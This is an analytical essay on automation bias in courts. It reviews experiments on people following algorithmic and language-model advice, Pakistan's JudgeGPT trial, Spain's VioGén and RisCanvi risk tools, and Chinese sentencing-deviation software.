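Overriding a recommendation improves decisions only if the judge is right more often than the software in those cases. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested this for bail decisions in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, using the random assignment of cases to judges. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10%, only about six of the 62 judges in the sample, beat the algorithm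 on both accuracy and fairness.

To find out what the successful judges did differently, the researchers collected case-report details that the algorithm had not used. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges were much less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of misconduct. Because there were so few judges, these patterns are only suggestive.

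In Dane County the commissioner did better than the tool, which seems to contradict this result, but the two teams measured different things. Angelova and colleagues judged overrides largely by misconduct among released defendants, while the commissioner's advantage came from avoiding needless bail. The algorithms and courts also differed, and Hanson may be better at these decisions than most judges.

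The finding also matters for the duty to give reasons. A judge who writes that a defendant lives in another state and a judge who cites an aggravating circumstance have both named a specific fact about the defendant. Both explanations would probably satisfy a court that checks whether the judge gave reasons, and both look more thoughtful than a score alone. An appeal court that read only the two judgments would struggle to tell which judge had improved on the algorithm.

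## Experiments on when people follow a machine's assessment

The Dane County trial measured bail decisions, but nobody could tell which individual recommendations were wrong or how much of the file the commissioner had read. Laboratory experiments can provide this information because the researcher decides in advance when the machine will be wrong. They address three effects that discussions of automation bias often conflate. People may follow wrong advice. They may also search less because a machine is supposed to alert them to problems. Finally, a score can lead them to give one aim of the law, such as preventing crime, more weight relative to the others, even if the score is right and they have read everything.

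Most of the experiments used students or online volunteers and fairly simple software. Since 2024, researchers have also tested language models with law students and serving judges.

### Missed alarms and wrong instructions

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that announced these events and recommended what to press.

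The aid gave no prompt in 6 of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.18. In another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. There is no comparison group for this result because students without the aid received no instructions. But the students knew that the instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, so following the wrong instructions was plainly a mistake.

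Wisconsin's supreme court hoped that a written warning would make judges careful with COMPAS. These students were also warned, and they estimated that the aid was about 82% reliable when it was actually 94% reliable. They still followed most of its wrong instructions. Evidently, people can doubt a machine in general and still not check it in a particular case. But the students were also busy with the joystick, and a judge with an hour for a file might do better.

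The aid also raised the overall score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, so a court that looked only at total accuracy would have judged it favorably.

### Whether having to justify a decision helps

The duty to give reasons could protect against automation bias if people check a machine more carefully when they must answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 by making some people accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Those people showed less of both forms of automation bias.

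The results for professionals are less encouraging. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an abstract from 1996, reports that students and commercial pilots who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots in a flight simulator and found that it made no significant difference. Only the pilots' own sense of being accountable was associated with more checking. When explaining what they had done, some pilots also falsely remembered warning signs that had never appeared. A judge who writes reasons after following a score could make the same kind of honest mistake.

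Two small experiments on accountability also had mixed results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but not among students who had to answer for their performance. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people did a task with AI partners. Those who expected to have to justify their strategy took longer and did worse individually, although their AI partners did better.

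This modestly supports the duty to give reasons, but the support depends on what people have to justify. The students in the 2000 experiment were accountable for accuracy, and the 1996 abstract concerns people who felt accountable for how they had used the machine. A judge has to justify the outcome, and the Wisconsin cases suggest that a judge can do so without having checked anything. In *Loomis*, Justice Abrahamson proposed that judges discuss on the record how the tool's weaknesses bear on the defendant, which is closer to what seems to work in the laboratory. Public blame is another kind of accountability, and in Albright's account of Kentucky it gives judges a reason to prefer whichever decision is easier to defend, not to check the score.

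### Small shifts towards a risk score

Experiments with risk scores began with lay people predicting whether real defendants would reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in a 2019 study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. This figure doesn't measure how often people rejected the advice, because some already agreed with it, but it does suggest that a score alone sways few people who have already made up their minds.

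In another 2019 experiment, by Green and Chen, participants who saw a score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than if they had always followed the score. The score reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but its influence on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race.

If a risk score anchors people, their final predictions should depend on whether they see it before or after making their own. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reuses data from an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, in which 531 lay people predicted rearrests among offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania. Some saw the score straight away, while others made a prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that seeing the score first anchored people to it. This slightly weakens the case for having judges note a provisional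 view before they open the risk report. However, participants spent less than ten seconds on most cases, and a judge who has spent a morning on a case may hold on to a first view more firmly.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), who ran the three Dutch experiments on deference to algorithms, also tested whether people follow advice selectively. In their second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice from software or a person when it matched a stereotype about the group concerned. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not reproduce this result, possibly because of the benefits scandal. An overall adherence rate would not reveal selective following, because a person who accepts half of the recommendations for every group can have the same rate as one who accepts the harsh ones mainly for one group.

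### How a correct score can change the decision

In a later experiment, published in 2021, Green and Chen asked 2,140 lay people to make decisions as well as predictions. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided whether to grant government loans. In both settings, avoiding risk is only one of several aims of the law or policy.

Seeing a risk score changed how much weight participants gave to risk. In the bail setting, they reacted more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan setting, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. These effects did not depend on participants believing an inaccurate score, so neither teaching judges about a tool's error rate nor making the tool more accurate would prevent them.

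Skeem, Scurich and Monahan found a related effect in a rare experiment with real judges, published in 2020. They gave 340 judges a short description of an offender and varied whether he was relatively poor or well off and whether the file contained a risk assessment. With the assessment, judges were less likely to imprison the well-off offender but more likely to imprison the poor one. One plausible explanation is that judges see poverty as reducing blame when they consider what an offender deserves, but as a cause of future crime when a risk assessment turns their attention to prediction. A judge could cite the offender's poverty as a reason for imprisoning him or for not doing so.

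Language models could shift the weight of legal considerations in other ways. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant appeared and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy did not, roughly the reverse of the earlier finding for the judges. No judge in this experiment worked from the model's answer, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. But if a judge starts from a draft that leaves out the sympathetic facts, someone has to remember those facts and add them back.

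### Law students checking debt cases with a language model

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether legally trained people follow a language model's mistakes. A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant because the defendant has not responded. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opponent to point out a defect. Court attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen legal requirements.

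The Los Angeles court was already missing many defects before any software was introduced. The researchers audited 188 cases in which it had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment entirely, such as a claim brought too late.

They then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement it recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", explains why in a sentence or two, and links to the passage in the case file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed up to twelve cases each, with a limit of ten minutes per case. Chance determined which of them had the assistant. The share of correct answers was:

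| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance of the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |

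On average the assistant raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time spent on each requirement by about a quarter. Students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, which they could not have done by simply copying its answers. The difference was not statistically significant.

Worledge and colleagues also counted the cases in which students with the assistant accepted a wrong recommendation but students without it reached the right answer. This measure resembles the excess of followed errors in the example of the two judges. They found a few such cases for most requirements, which suggests that automation bias was real but small. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and using it was worthwhile because it helped them avoid clearly more errors than it caused.

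The totals don't show that the experiment included too few serious defects to establish much about them. In 11 reviews the right answer was to refuse judgment. Going by the reported rates, students alone refused in 8 of these and students with the assistant in 9. Students alone caught 13 of 19 defects in the debtor's address, and those with the assistant caught 12. The clearest improvement was in catching requests for more money than the complaint allowed, which rose from 11 of 18 without the assistant to 17 with it.

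The design also affects how far the result applies to the court. When time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which would have put slower reviewers at a disadvantage. But all the students had a checklist and more than twice the time that court attorneys have. The court had refused none of the requests in a sample of 92, although six had defects serious enough for refusal. The assistant might therefore help busy attorneys more than it helped the students, but they might also check its recommendations less. Only an experiment that allowed four minutes per case could show which happens.

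The links to the file probably explain much of the result. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which free-text explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, and others in which explanations that let people verify the answer made them less likely to. They describe a similar contrast in a 2024 study of 206 law students by Nielsen and colleagues. Highlighting the relevant passages of a legal complaint cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries on their own improved neither speed nor quality. A student shown the right page can check a payment date in seconds, but no page allows the same quick check of a claim that a defendant shows no remorse.

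The students also ticked boxes instead of writing reasons, so the experiment tested accuracy and speed but not whether the software's reasoning would have replaced their own in a judgment. In an earlier study of legal drafting, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 59 law students access to GPT-4 and found that they worked much faster with little or no change in quality.

### Pakistan's judges and JudgeGPT

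The largest experiment with serving judges took place in Pakistan, which has fewer than two judges for every 100,000 people. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (*Courts of Tomorrow*, 2026) worked with the country's judicial academy to test JudgeGPT, a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. JudgeGPT searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes before answering, and its footnotes link to its sources.

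The experiment covered 1,559 trial judges, about half of those in the country. A random draw gave 1,197 of them the chatbot and six evening classes on how to use it, including how to check its citations. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course.

Training affected how much judges used the chatbot more than access did. Judges who took the special classes sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the chatbot but took only the general course. Mehmood and colleagues classified the prompts and found that judges mainly wanted legal research and help with writing. The special classes moved them towards improving and summarising text, and away from having the chatbot write whole passages or answer open legal questions, where mistakes are hardest to catch.

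Districts where more judges had the chatbot and the special training closed more cases. When about a fifth of a district's judges had both, the district closed an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. This estimate may be too high. If the whole increase came from those judges, each must have closed roughly 30% more cases. Judges in the study decided an average of 115 cases a month and, over the nine months in question, sent about one prompt for every five cases. A few prompts might save hours on a long judgment, but a 30% gain from so little use is hard to believe. The court records also cover only one year after the chatbot's introduction.

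The experiment also bears on the duty to give reasons, because Mehmood and colleagues collected about 4,000 judgments the judges wrote before and after the training. Judgments did not become significantly shorter or contain significantly fewer legal arguments. When a GPT model compared earlier and later judgments by the same judge, it rated the later one better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with the chatbot and special training, and in 42% for those without the chatbot. A language model may well favour prose polished by another language model. As a check, two Pakistani lawyers rated a sample, and their combined verdict matched the model's 71% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. But the judges had handed in the judgments as coursework, so they may have chosen their better ones.

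Judges' written reasons did not get shorter in Pakistan, although they should have if the capture claim were right. However, a chatbot can write reasons as easily as it can produce a result, so the length of a judgment no longer indicates how much work the judge did. It matters more whether the judge or the software chose the arguments, which the published measures of the judgments cannot show. Those measures suggest that the specially trained judges' texts contained more AI-written prose, but the difference could be due to chance.

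The researchers also did not measure how often judges accepted a wrong answer, and *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) points out that they do not report how often the chatbot invented material. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell very slightly, which is somewhat reassuring, but higher courts may take years to decide whether the judgments were right. A litigant may also not know that a cited precedent does not support the point.

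The judges' working hours also leave it unclear whether those with the chatbot searched less. They reported no significant change in the roughly 16 hours a week they spent on legal research and writing. If they also closed more cases, they spent less time on each. The chatbot may have found the right precedent faster, or the judges may have stopped looking after its first answer. By the end, 55% of the judges without JudgeGPT described themselves as frequent users of generative AI, so the experiment compares judges who had a purpose-built tool with judges many of whom often used other AI tools.

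### From the laboratory to the courtroom

Lay participants differ from judges in experience and stakes. An online volunteer who makes a wrong prediction might lose a small bonus, while a judge risks public blame. That risk could make judges either more careful than volunteers or more eager to follow the score. Experience does not make judges immune to the underlying tendencies. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments in which professional judges showed anchoring and other biases.

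Short written cases are also unrealistically tidy, with a few relevant facts in a standard format. A real file may hold a police report, a victim's statement and much that has no bearing on risk. Some experiments told participants after each case whether they had been right, which judges seldom learn. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think this feedback explains why lay people did so well in one of those experiments. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge's readiness to follow predictions as depending partly on the design of the experiment itself, so the same judge might respond differently in another trial.

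Judges often do not search a case file thoroughly even without a machine's assessment, though laboratory studies of whether such assessments make people search less assume that they would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, which found that judges who claimed to weigh many factors in setting bail seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a 2001 experiment by Dhami and Ayton, a rule using just two factors best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. Where judges already rely on the prosecutor, a score may replace the prosecutor's recommendation without making anyone read the file less carefully, and a defendant might gain if the score is more accurate.

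Workload is the condition that matters most to Simoncini's argument, but it is the one we learn least about from these experiments. None of them gave some judges a long list of cases and others a short one, with the same recommendations, to see who accepted more of the wrong ones. Such an experiment would be easy to design, and it is becoming more urgent because judges are already using these tools. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that more than 60% of the 112 US federal judges who replied had used generative AI in their judicial work, though fewer than one in four used it daily or weekly.

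## VioGén and RisCanvi in Spain: scores that reach the judge through official reports

In most of the experiments, people saw the machine's answer directly and knew where it came from. In Spain, judges receive the results of two risk assessment instruments, VioGén and RisCanvi, through official reports. A police officer or a member of prison staff fills in a form, accepts or changes the computed result, and includes it in the report. The score is then also an official's opinion, and the judge may be unable to tell whether the official examined the case or simply agreed with the software.

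VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner or former partner will suffer another attack. The Interior Ministry introduced it in 2007, and police use it everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. RisCanvi assesses prisoners in Catalonia.

### From the police questionnaire to the judge

The Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) sets out the procedure for the latest version, VioGén-2, which took effect on 30 June 2025:

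1. An officer interviews the woman, compares her account with other sources such as witnesses and documents, and fills in the form. She may not fill it in herself. The officer marks each risk indicator "yes", "no" or "not known".
2. The software combines the answers and assigns a low, medium, high or extreme level of risk. It does not use machine learning.
3. The officer may raise the level because of signs that the form does not cover, but may not lower it. Each level comes with police protection measures that officers must carry out.
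4. The software produces a report with the answers and the level, and the police include it in the file they send to the judge and the prosecutor. If the answers suggest that the violence could become lethal, the report adds an alert and recommends further assessment by the court.
5. After an urgent hearing, the judge decides whether to grant a protection order, which can forbid the man to approach the woman. The law requires reasonable signs of a crime and "an objective situation of risk for the victim".

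Police protection therefore depends on the risk level before any judge sees the case, and a judge's order may not add much to it. In January 2022 police near Madrid accepted a low rating for Lobna Hemid, whose husband had beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. She obtained a restraining order a few days later, but her family and friends said he largely ignored it. According to her brother-in-law in The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), her lawyer had said the police "won't do anything, it has a low risk score". Her husband killed her seven weeks after the beating. The low score had not stopped the court from granting an order, but it still limited the protection she received.

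### Why officers leave most levels unchanged

Officers leave the risk level computed by VioGén unchanged in 95% of cases, according to the best-known figure on the system. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, takes this figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. Officials gave The New York Times about the same figure in 2024, though it is unclear whether it came from a new count. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating their decisions to the system.

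That conclusion goes too far, because a 95% adherence rate does not by itself prove automation bias. The rate is much higher than the 75.5% in Dane County, but the court commissioner there read a score that other people had prepared. Spanish officers supply the answers themselves, so the level already reflects their view of the case. Under the current protocol, they can also redo the form until they send the file to court. An officer who finds the level too low can therefore correct an answer instead of overriding the result, but one who finds it too high cannot change it.

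Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, recommends that people state their own decision before they see the machine's. If police forces did this, researchers could measure how often the computed risk level changes an officer's view.

Even so, there is reason to suspect that some officers rely too much on the software. Raising a risk level commits the police to more work, and in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. Eticas cites a suggestion that officers question the system less as their workload grows. That would fit Simoncini's argument about convenience, but overworked officers would have the same reason to choose low levels without the software.

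### The killing of Stefany González Escarramán

In September 2016 Stefany González Escarramán, aged 26, told the Guardia Civil near Seville that her husband had punched her in the face and choked her. Something he threw had hit their three-year-old child. After an interview of about five hours, VioGén rated her risk as *no apreciado* (no particular risk detected), the lowest of its five levels at the time.

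She went to court the next day with a black eye to ask for a restraining order. The judge refused it, citing the VioGén score and the husband's lack of a criminal record, as The New York Times reported. About a month later he stabbed her to death in front of their children.

Her family claimed compensation from the state, and the National High Court ruled in their favour on 30 September 2020. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021) quotes the ruling at length and gives the victim a different name, but the facts match. The family argued that the police rating had directly caused the judge's refusal. The court replied that no law obliges a judge to follow such a rating and that only the judge can decide whether an objective risk exists. It described the rating as useful specialist advice.

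The court nevertheless held the Interior Ministry liable, because the officers had missed a risk that existed. For the details it relied on a dissenting opinion from the Council of State, the government's advisory body, whose majority had recommended rejecting the claim. The dissent listed several things that the officers had overlooked or failed to investigate:

- A medical report recorded grazes on the woman's neck and a bruise under her eye. Her husband said she had attacked him, but he had no injuries.
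- His mother had seen the attack, and neighbours might have known about six months of earlier violence. The officers should have looked for witnesses.
- The woman told staff at a municipal support centre that he had tried to kill his first wife in the Dominican Republic, where he had been a police officer. Spanish police could have asked that country for his record.
- Five days after she reported him, he walked into the support centre during her appointment. Staff described her as shaking and barely able to speak. The Guardia Civil was in contact with the centre six days before her death but did not change the rating.

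The dissent concluded that a proper investigation would have led to a high or extreme rating. It also found no trace of the completed forms in the file, although the court accepted that the officers had formally followed the protocol. The court mainly criticised the officers for what they had failed to find out, and even a perfect formula would have given a poor result with the answers they had. Estévez Mendoza, in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, nevertheless describes the ruling as compensation for a "calculation error".

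### The reasons no court reviewed

Both reasons the judge reportedly gave depended on the same thin investigation, in which the police had not checked the husband's record abroad. A clean record had probably already helped to lower the score, so the judge may have counted one fact twice, as in *Loomis*.

The judge also had contrary information. Her written order mentioned the woman's statement that her husband had forced her to have sex, followed by "(sic)". The dissent found the "(sic)" incomprehensible because the statement described a possible rape. Even under the formal duty to give reasons, the judge should have addressed the statement.

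No higher court examined whether she had answered it. González Escarramán had a duty lawyer at the hearing, but nobody appealed. The National High Court could not rule on the judge's decision because the family had not used the separate procedure for claiming that a judge made a legal error. When it set the compensation, however, it named the refusal as one of the causes of the harm. It awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each of the two children, less than half of what they had asked for.

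The case is the clearest example so far of a judge citing a mistaken evaluation before a terrible outcome. It does not prove that the score changed her decision, because she might have refused the order anyway given the husband's clean record and the couple's conflicting accounts. It does support Simoncini's point about liability, because the state had to pay compensation for the mistaken evaluation while the decision that relied on it went unreviewed.

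Judges do not generally seem to treat a low risk level as a reason to refuse a protection order. Magro Servet cites official statistics showing that they granted 71% of requested orders. In 2024, 83% of the women in active VioGén cases had a rating indicating little risk. The two figures cover different years and groups, and women who ask for an order may face more danger than the rest. But unless that difference is very large, judges must often be granting orders to women with low ratings.

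### What a low rating means

A judge can easily misread a "low" VioGén rating. The Ministerio del Interior defines the current low level as roughly the average risk within a group of victims, which is much higher than the average for women in Spain. According to ministry figures reported by The New York Times, about 14% of women rated low and 8% of those given the former lowest rating reported further harm. A judge could reasonably find an objective risk at either level.

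The newspaper also examined judicial reports on 98 women who had been assessed and later killed, and found that 55 of them had one of the two lowest ratings. Most women in the system have such a rating. Using the 83% share from 2024 as a rough guide, about 81 of the 98 would have had one if the ratings were unrelated to danger. The ratings probably distinguish between more and less dangerous cases, but far too weakly for a low rating to rule out a killing.

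In a similar defence, the ministry says homicides are too rare to predict accurately, since about 0.03% of the 814,000 women reported as victims since 2007 were killed after an assessment. Some were killed more than a year after their first assessment, or by a different partner. The ministry also points out that repeat attacks fell from 40% to about 15% of cases. But Spain had also passed a major law on violence against women in 2004 and expanded police protection, so it is unclear how much of the fall is due to the score.

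### What changed in 2025

VioGén-2 no longer has the risk level *no apreciado*. The Ministerio del Interior explains that the name was inaccurate because some women rated at this level later suffered serious attacks. Officials told The New York Times (*Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism*, 2025) that the changes were part of a long-planned update and that more detailed information about victims would make predictions more accurate. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, told the newspaper that the government needed a period of "self-criticism" and that the system should also use health and education records.

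The new protocol sets a deadline that was missing in the González Escarramán case in 2016. Police must now reassess a woman with the lowest rating and no protection order within 90 days, and sooner if they learn something new about the man or the circumstances. The 90-day limit would not have helped González Escarramán, who died within a month, but the duty to respond to new information might have, if the officers had recognised that the incident at the support centre was important.

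Officers still don't have to tell the court about a follow-up assessment unless the risk level rises. A judge who refused an order will therefore not hear about a reassessment that left a doubtful low rating in place.

### RisCanvi and decisions on leave and parole

RisCanvi works more slowly than VioGén because prison staff assess people they may have known for years. The Catalan prison service developed it with the University of Barcelona and began using it in 2009. It weighs 43 factors, according to Eticas, and estimates several risks. IRCAI, an international AI research centre, lists violent reoffending, reoffending in general, self-harm, violence in prison and breaches of the conditions of leave. RisCanvi rates each risk green for low, yellow for medium or red for high.

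RisCanvi's results inform decisions on temporary leave, transfers and parole. Staff do not have to agree with them, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff evaluations seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. This adherence rate is vaguer than VioGén's. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who heads Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that there was "no measurement and no inside data" on what people do with the algorithm's suggestions. Eticas's audit called the calculation opaque and found that frontline staff were confused about how the tool arrives at a risk level.

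The psychologist Antonio Andrés Pueyo, who has worked on Spanish risk assessment for many years, defended RisCanvi in the same article. He argued that it helps the justice department make fewer mistakes when releasing prisoners who might reoffend, and that it helps different professionals work together. RisCanvi could have both benefits even if staff agree with it too readily.

In Spain, specialised judges supervise prisons, decide on parole and hear prisoners' appeals over leave. There appears to be no published count of how often these judges cite RisCanvi or depart from a report that cites it. A count of citations would miss part of RisCanvi's influence. If staff write that a prisoner "presents a high risk of reoffending" because the RisCanvi screen was red, a judge can repeat those words without mentioning the tool.

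The result may also be out of date. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports on a study of 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents, including self-harm, between 2017 and 2022. At the time of the incident, 79% had no valid assessment, either because staff had never carried one out or because the last one had expired after six months. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025, but new weights would not fix missing or expired assessments.

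### Examining a score inside a report

Courts routinely rely on officials' reports because a judge cannot interview every neighbour or watch a prisoner for a year. A report that contains a score needs more care because it can seem to offer two assessments, the computed one and the officer's, when the officer has simply accepted the computed level.

The judge can check this because VioGén's report lists the answers. A low risk level based on many "not known" answers reflects gaps in the police investigation more than the risk the husband poses. The judge can compare the other answers with the medical report and the woman's testimony at the hearing, and can ask the police for a new assessment. Magro Servet also describes urgent risk assessments by forensic doctors, which a judge can order within 72 hours. Any of these steps gives the judge facts to cite in the written reasons. The colour of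 a RisCanvi result gives the judge less to cite unless the staff explain which factors produced it.

The accused man may need to contest a high VioGén level, and the woman a low one. Both can dispute the answers behind the level if their lawyers see the report in time, but they cannot test the weights, because the ministry has declined to disclose the formula, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Loomis had the same problem with COMPAS. In a 2025 issue of *Boletín Violencia de Género*, published by the Spanish judges' association Juezas y Jueces para la Democracia, María López and Ainhoa Izaguirre question VioGén's transparency and reliability and call for effective procedural safeguards.

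Only 35% of women knew their VioGén score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, so most did not know whether they had anything to contest. The 2025 protocol requires officers to tell each woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, but normally at the first follow-up assessment, after the judge has ruled on the protection order. Officers may tell her earlier if they think it appropriate. Otherwise, unless her lawyer finds the report in the police file, a woman with a low rating will learn of it only after the hearing at which she could have disputed it.

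## China's courts: software that flags sentences out of line with similar cases

In Spain, the judge receives the score in an official's report, whereas software in some Chinese courts compares the judge's own draft with judgments in similar past cases. If the difference is large, the judge's superiors may get involved. The software estimates the sentence other judges would have imposed, not how dangerous the offender is, as COMPAS and RisCanvi do.

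### From similar cases to an alert

Chinese judges already follow national sentencing guidelines. Wang (2025) describes their three steps in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("Substantive rules for standardised sentencing in the age of AI"). The judge sets a starting point from the basic facts of the offence, adds time for further facts to reach a base sentence, and then adjusts that sentence for circumstances such as a criminal record or a guilty plea. In Wang's example of a theft of 8,000 yuan, the first 3,000 yuan determine the starting point and the other 5,000 add time to it.

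The software adds a comparison with other judges' decisions. In a court with the full set of functions, it works roughly as follows:

1. The software extracts facts from the electronic case file, such as the offence and the sum stolen.
2. It retrieves statutes and past judgments with similar facts.
3. It calculates an expected sentence or range from those judgments.
4. It compares the judge's draft with the expected result. If they differ greatly, it raises an alert, so that the court's president or the head of the division can step in.

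*被敞视的法官* ("The judge under constant view"; Fan, 2024), the source for the fourth step, studies how digital case handling affects the supervision of judges. Fan cites an official count from the end of 2021, when 3,256 courts had software that automatically suggested similar cases. The count covers installed functions and does not measure how often judges opened the suggestions.

Alerts are less well documented. In 2018, the Supreme People's Court's *关于进一步全面落实司法责任制的实施意见* ("Opinions on fully implementing judicial responsibility") called for automatic warnings when the handling or result of a case deviates from the norm. Fan describes a Shanghai system with 23 warning points and one in Taizhou with 60 risk indicators and red, yellow and blue alerts. Both monitor case handling in general, and it is unclear how many of their alerts concern sentence length. Shanghai also has the 206 System, which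 assists with criminal cases. The Blavatnik School of Government (2025) lists a sentencing prediction system called Xiao Baogong.

Policy seems to be ahead of the courts. In *从经验理性到数字理性* ("From experience to digital reason"), Xiao, Ji and Niu (2024), three members of a Shanghai district court, still list deviation alerts among the features that similar-case software needs. Cai's (2023) *量刑信息系统建构的域外经验与中国方案* ("Sentencing information systems abroad and a Chinese proposal") treats a sentencing information system for China as something yet to be built.

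### The claim that judges must explain themselves to the software

Press reports from 2022 described a much stronger role for the software. Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, in the South China Morning Post, reported that AI had a part in every verdict. The Decoder, drawing on that newspaper, wrote that judges must consult the system before passing sentence and must explain in writing if they reject its advice. Other writers have often repeated this.

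The newspaper's source was *我国智慧法院体系工程的模式框架和创新实践* ("The framework and practice of China's smart court system"), an article by the head of the supreme court's information centre and his colleagues (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022). It is mainly about engineering, especially how to connect tens of thousands of information systems that local courts built separately. It does not support the claim, and the press accounts differ from it in other ways too.

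| Press accounts | Xu and colleagues' article |
|---|---|
| Judges must consult the system before passing sentence | Software recommends statutes and similar cases; no duty to consult it |
| A judge who rejects the advice must explain why in writing | No such duty |
| The average workload of judges fell by more than a third | Judges' routine desk work fell by more than 30% |
| The public saved 1.7 billion working hours in 2019–2021 | The public saved about 200,000 person-years |

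The last row matches only if a person works 24 hours a day all year, which suggests that somebody converted the figure carelessly.

The claim may have grown out of Chinese courts' real requirement that judges search for similar cases in certain situations. Software helps judges write the search report, but that report is not a defence of their decision against a machine's recommendation. A local court may have had a stricter rule, but it would not have applied nationwide.

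In December 2022, some months after the press reports, the Supreme People's Court issued a contrasting national policy, the *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Under Article 5, AI may not decide in the judge's place, its results are "for supplemental references only", and the person who decides remains responsible. Users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

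This right protects judges less than it seems to. Article 5 also lets court managers use AI results as a reference when they supervise judges, and Article 10 encourages courts to develop warnings about decisions that deviate from those in similar cases. A judge can close a window that suggests a sentence, but may have no right to turn off a warning sent to the court president, who could count as its user.

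Formally, then, a judge who departs from the software's result only has to give reasons, as in any judgment. Liu (2026), in *差异化判决的说理义务及其逻辑展开* ("The duty to give reasons for differing judgments"), argues that a judge whose judgment differs from similar cases should have a special duty to explain which difference in the facts, the values at stake or the reading of the law justifies the result. Liu's proposal concerns similar cases in general, not software. Wang, who writes about software, warns against setting too many conditions for departing from the predicted sentence.

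A judge whose draft has triggered an alert may also have to defend it inside the court, at a meeting of judges or before the adjudication committee, a body of senior judges that discusses difficult cases. Fan notes that court presidents have considerable control over which cases go to either group. As in Kentucky, departing from the software's evaluation is then more work than agreeing with it, but in China the defendant never gets to read the judge's internal explanation.

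### Pressure from supervisors

Chinese court presidents supervised judges long before they had this software. They approved some draft judgments before the court issued them, and reviewers graded finished cases. Fan argues that digital case handling lets supervisors follow every stage of a case while the judge is still working on it. He compares the result to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching.

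Most of the time the software issues no alert, because the judge's work stays within the preset standards. Wang points out that an alert compares only the final sentence with the prediction, so it cannot show whether the difference comes from the seriousness of the offence or from the judge's view of the offender's future.

Supervisors also control judges' careers. Appraisal results affect a judge's grade, bonus and post, and judges may be liable for serious errors. Fan quotes a Shanghai court publication that treats checklists for common types of case as the standard for deciding whether a judge got a case wrong. He concludes that a judge who wants to do well in the appraisal will use less discretion, keep to the formal standards and close more cases.

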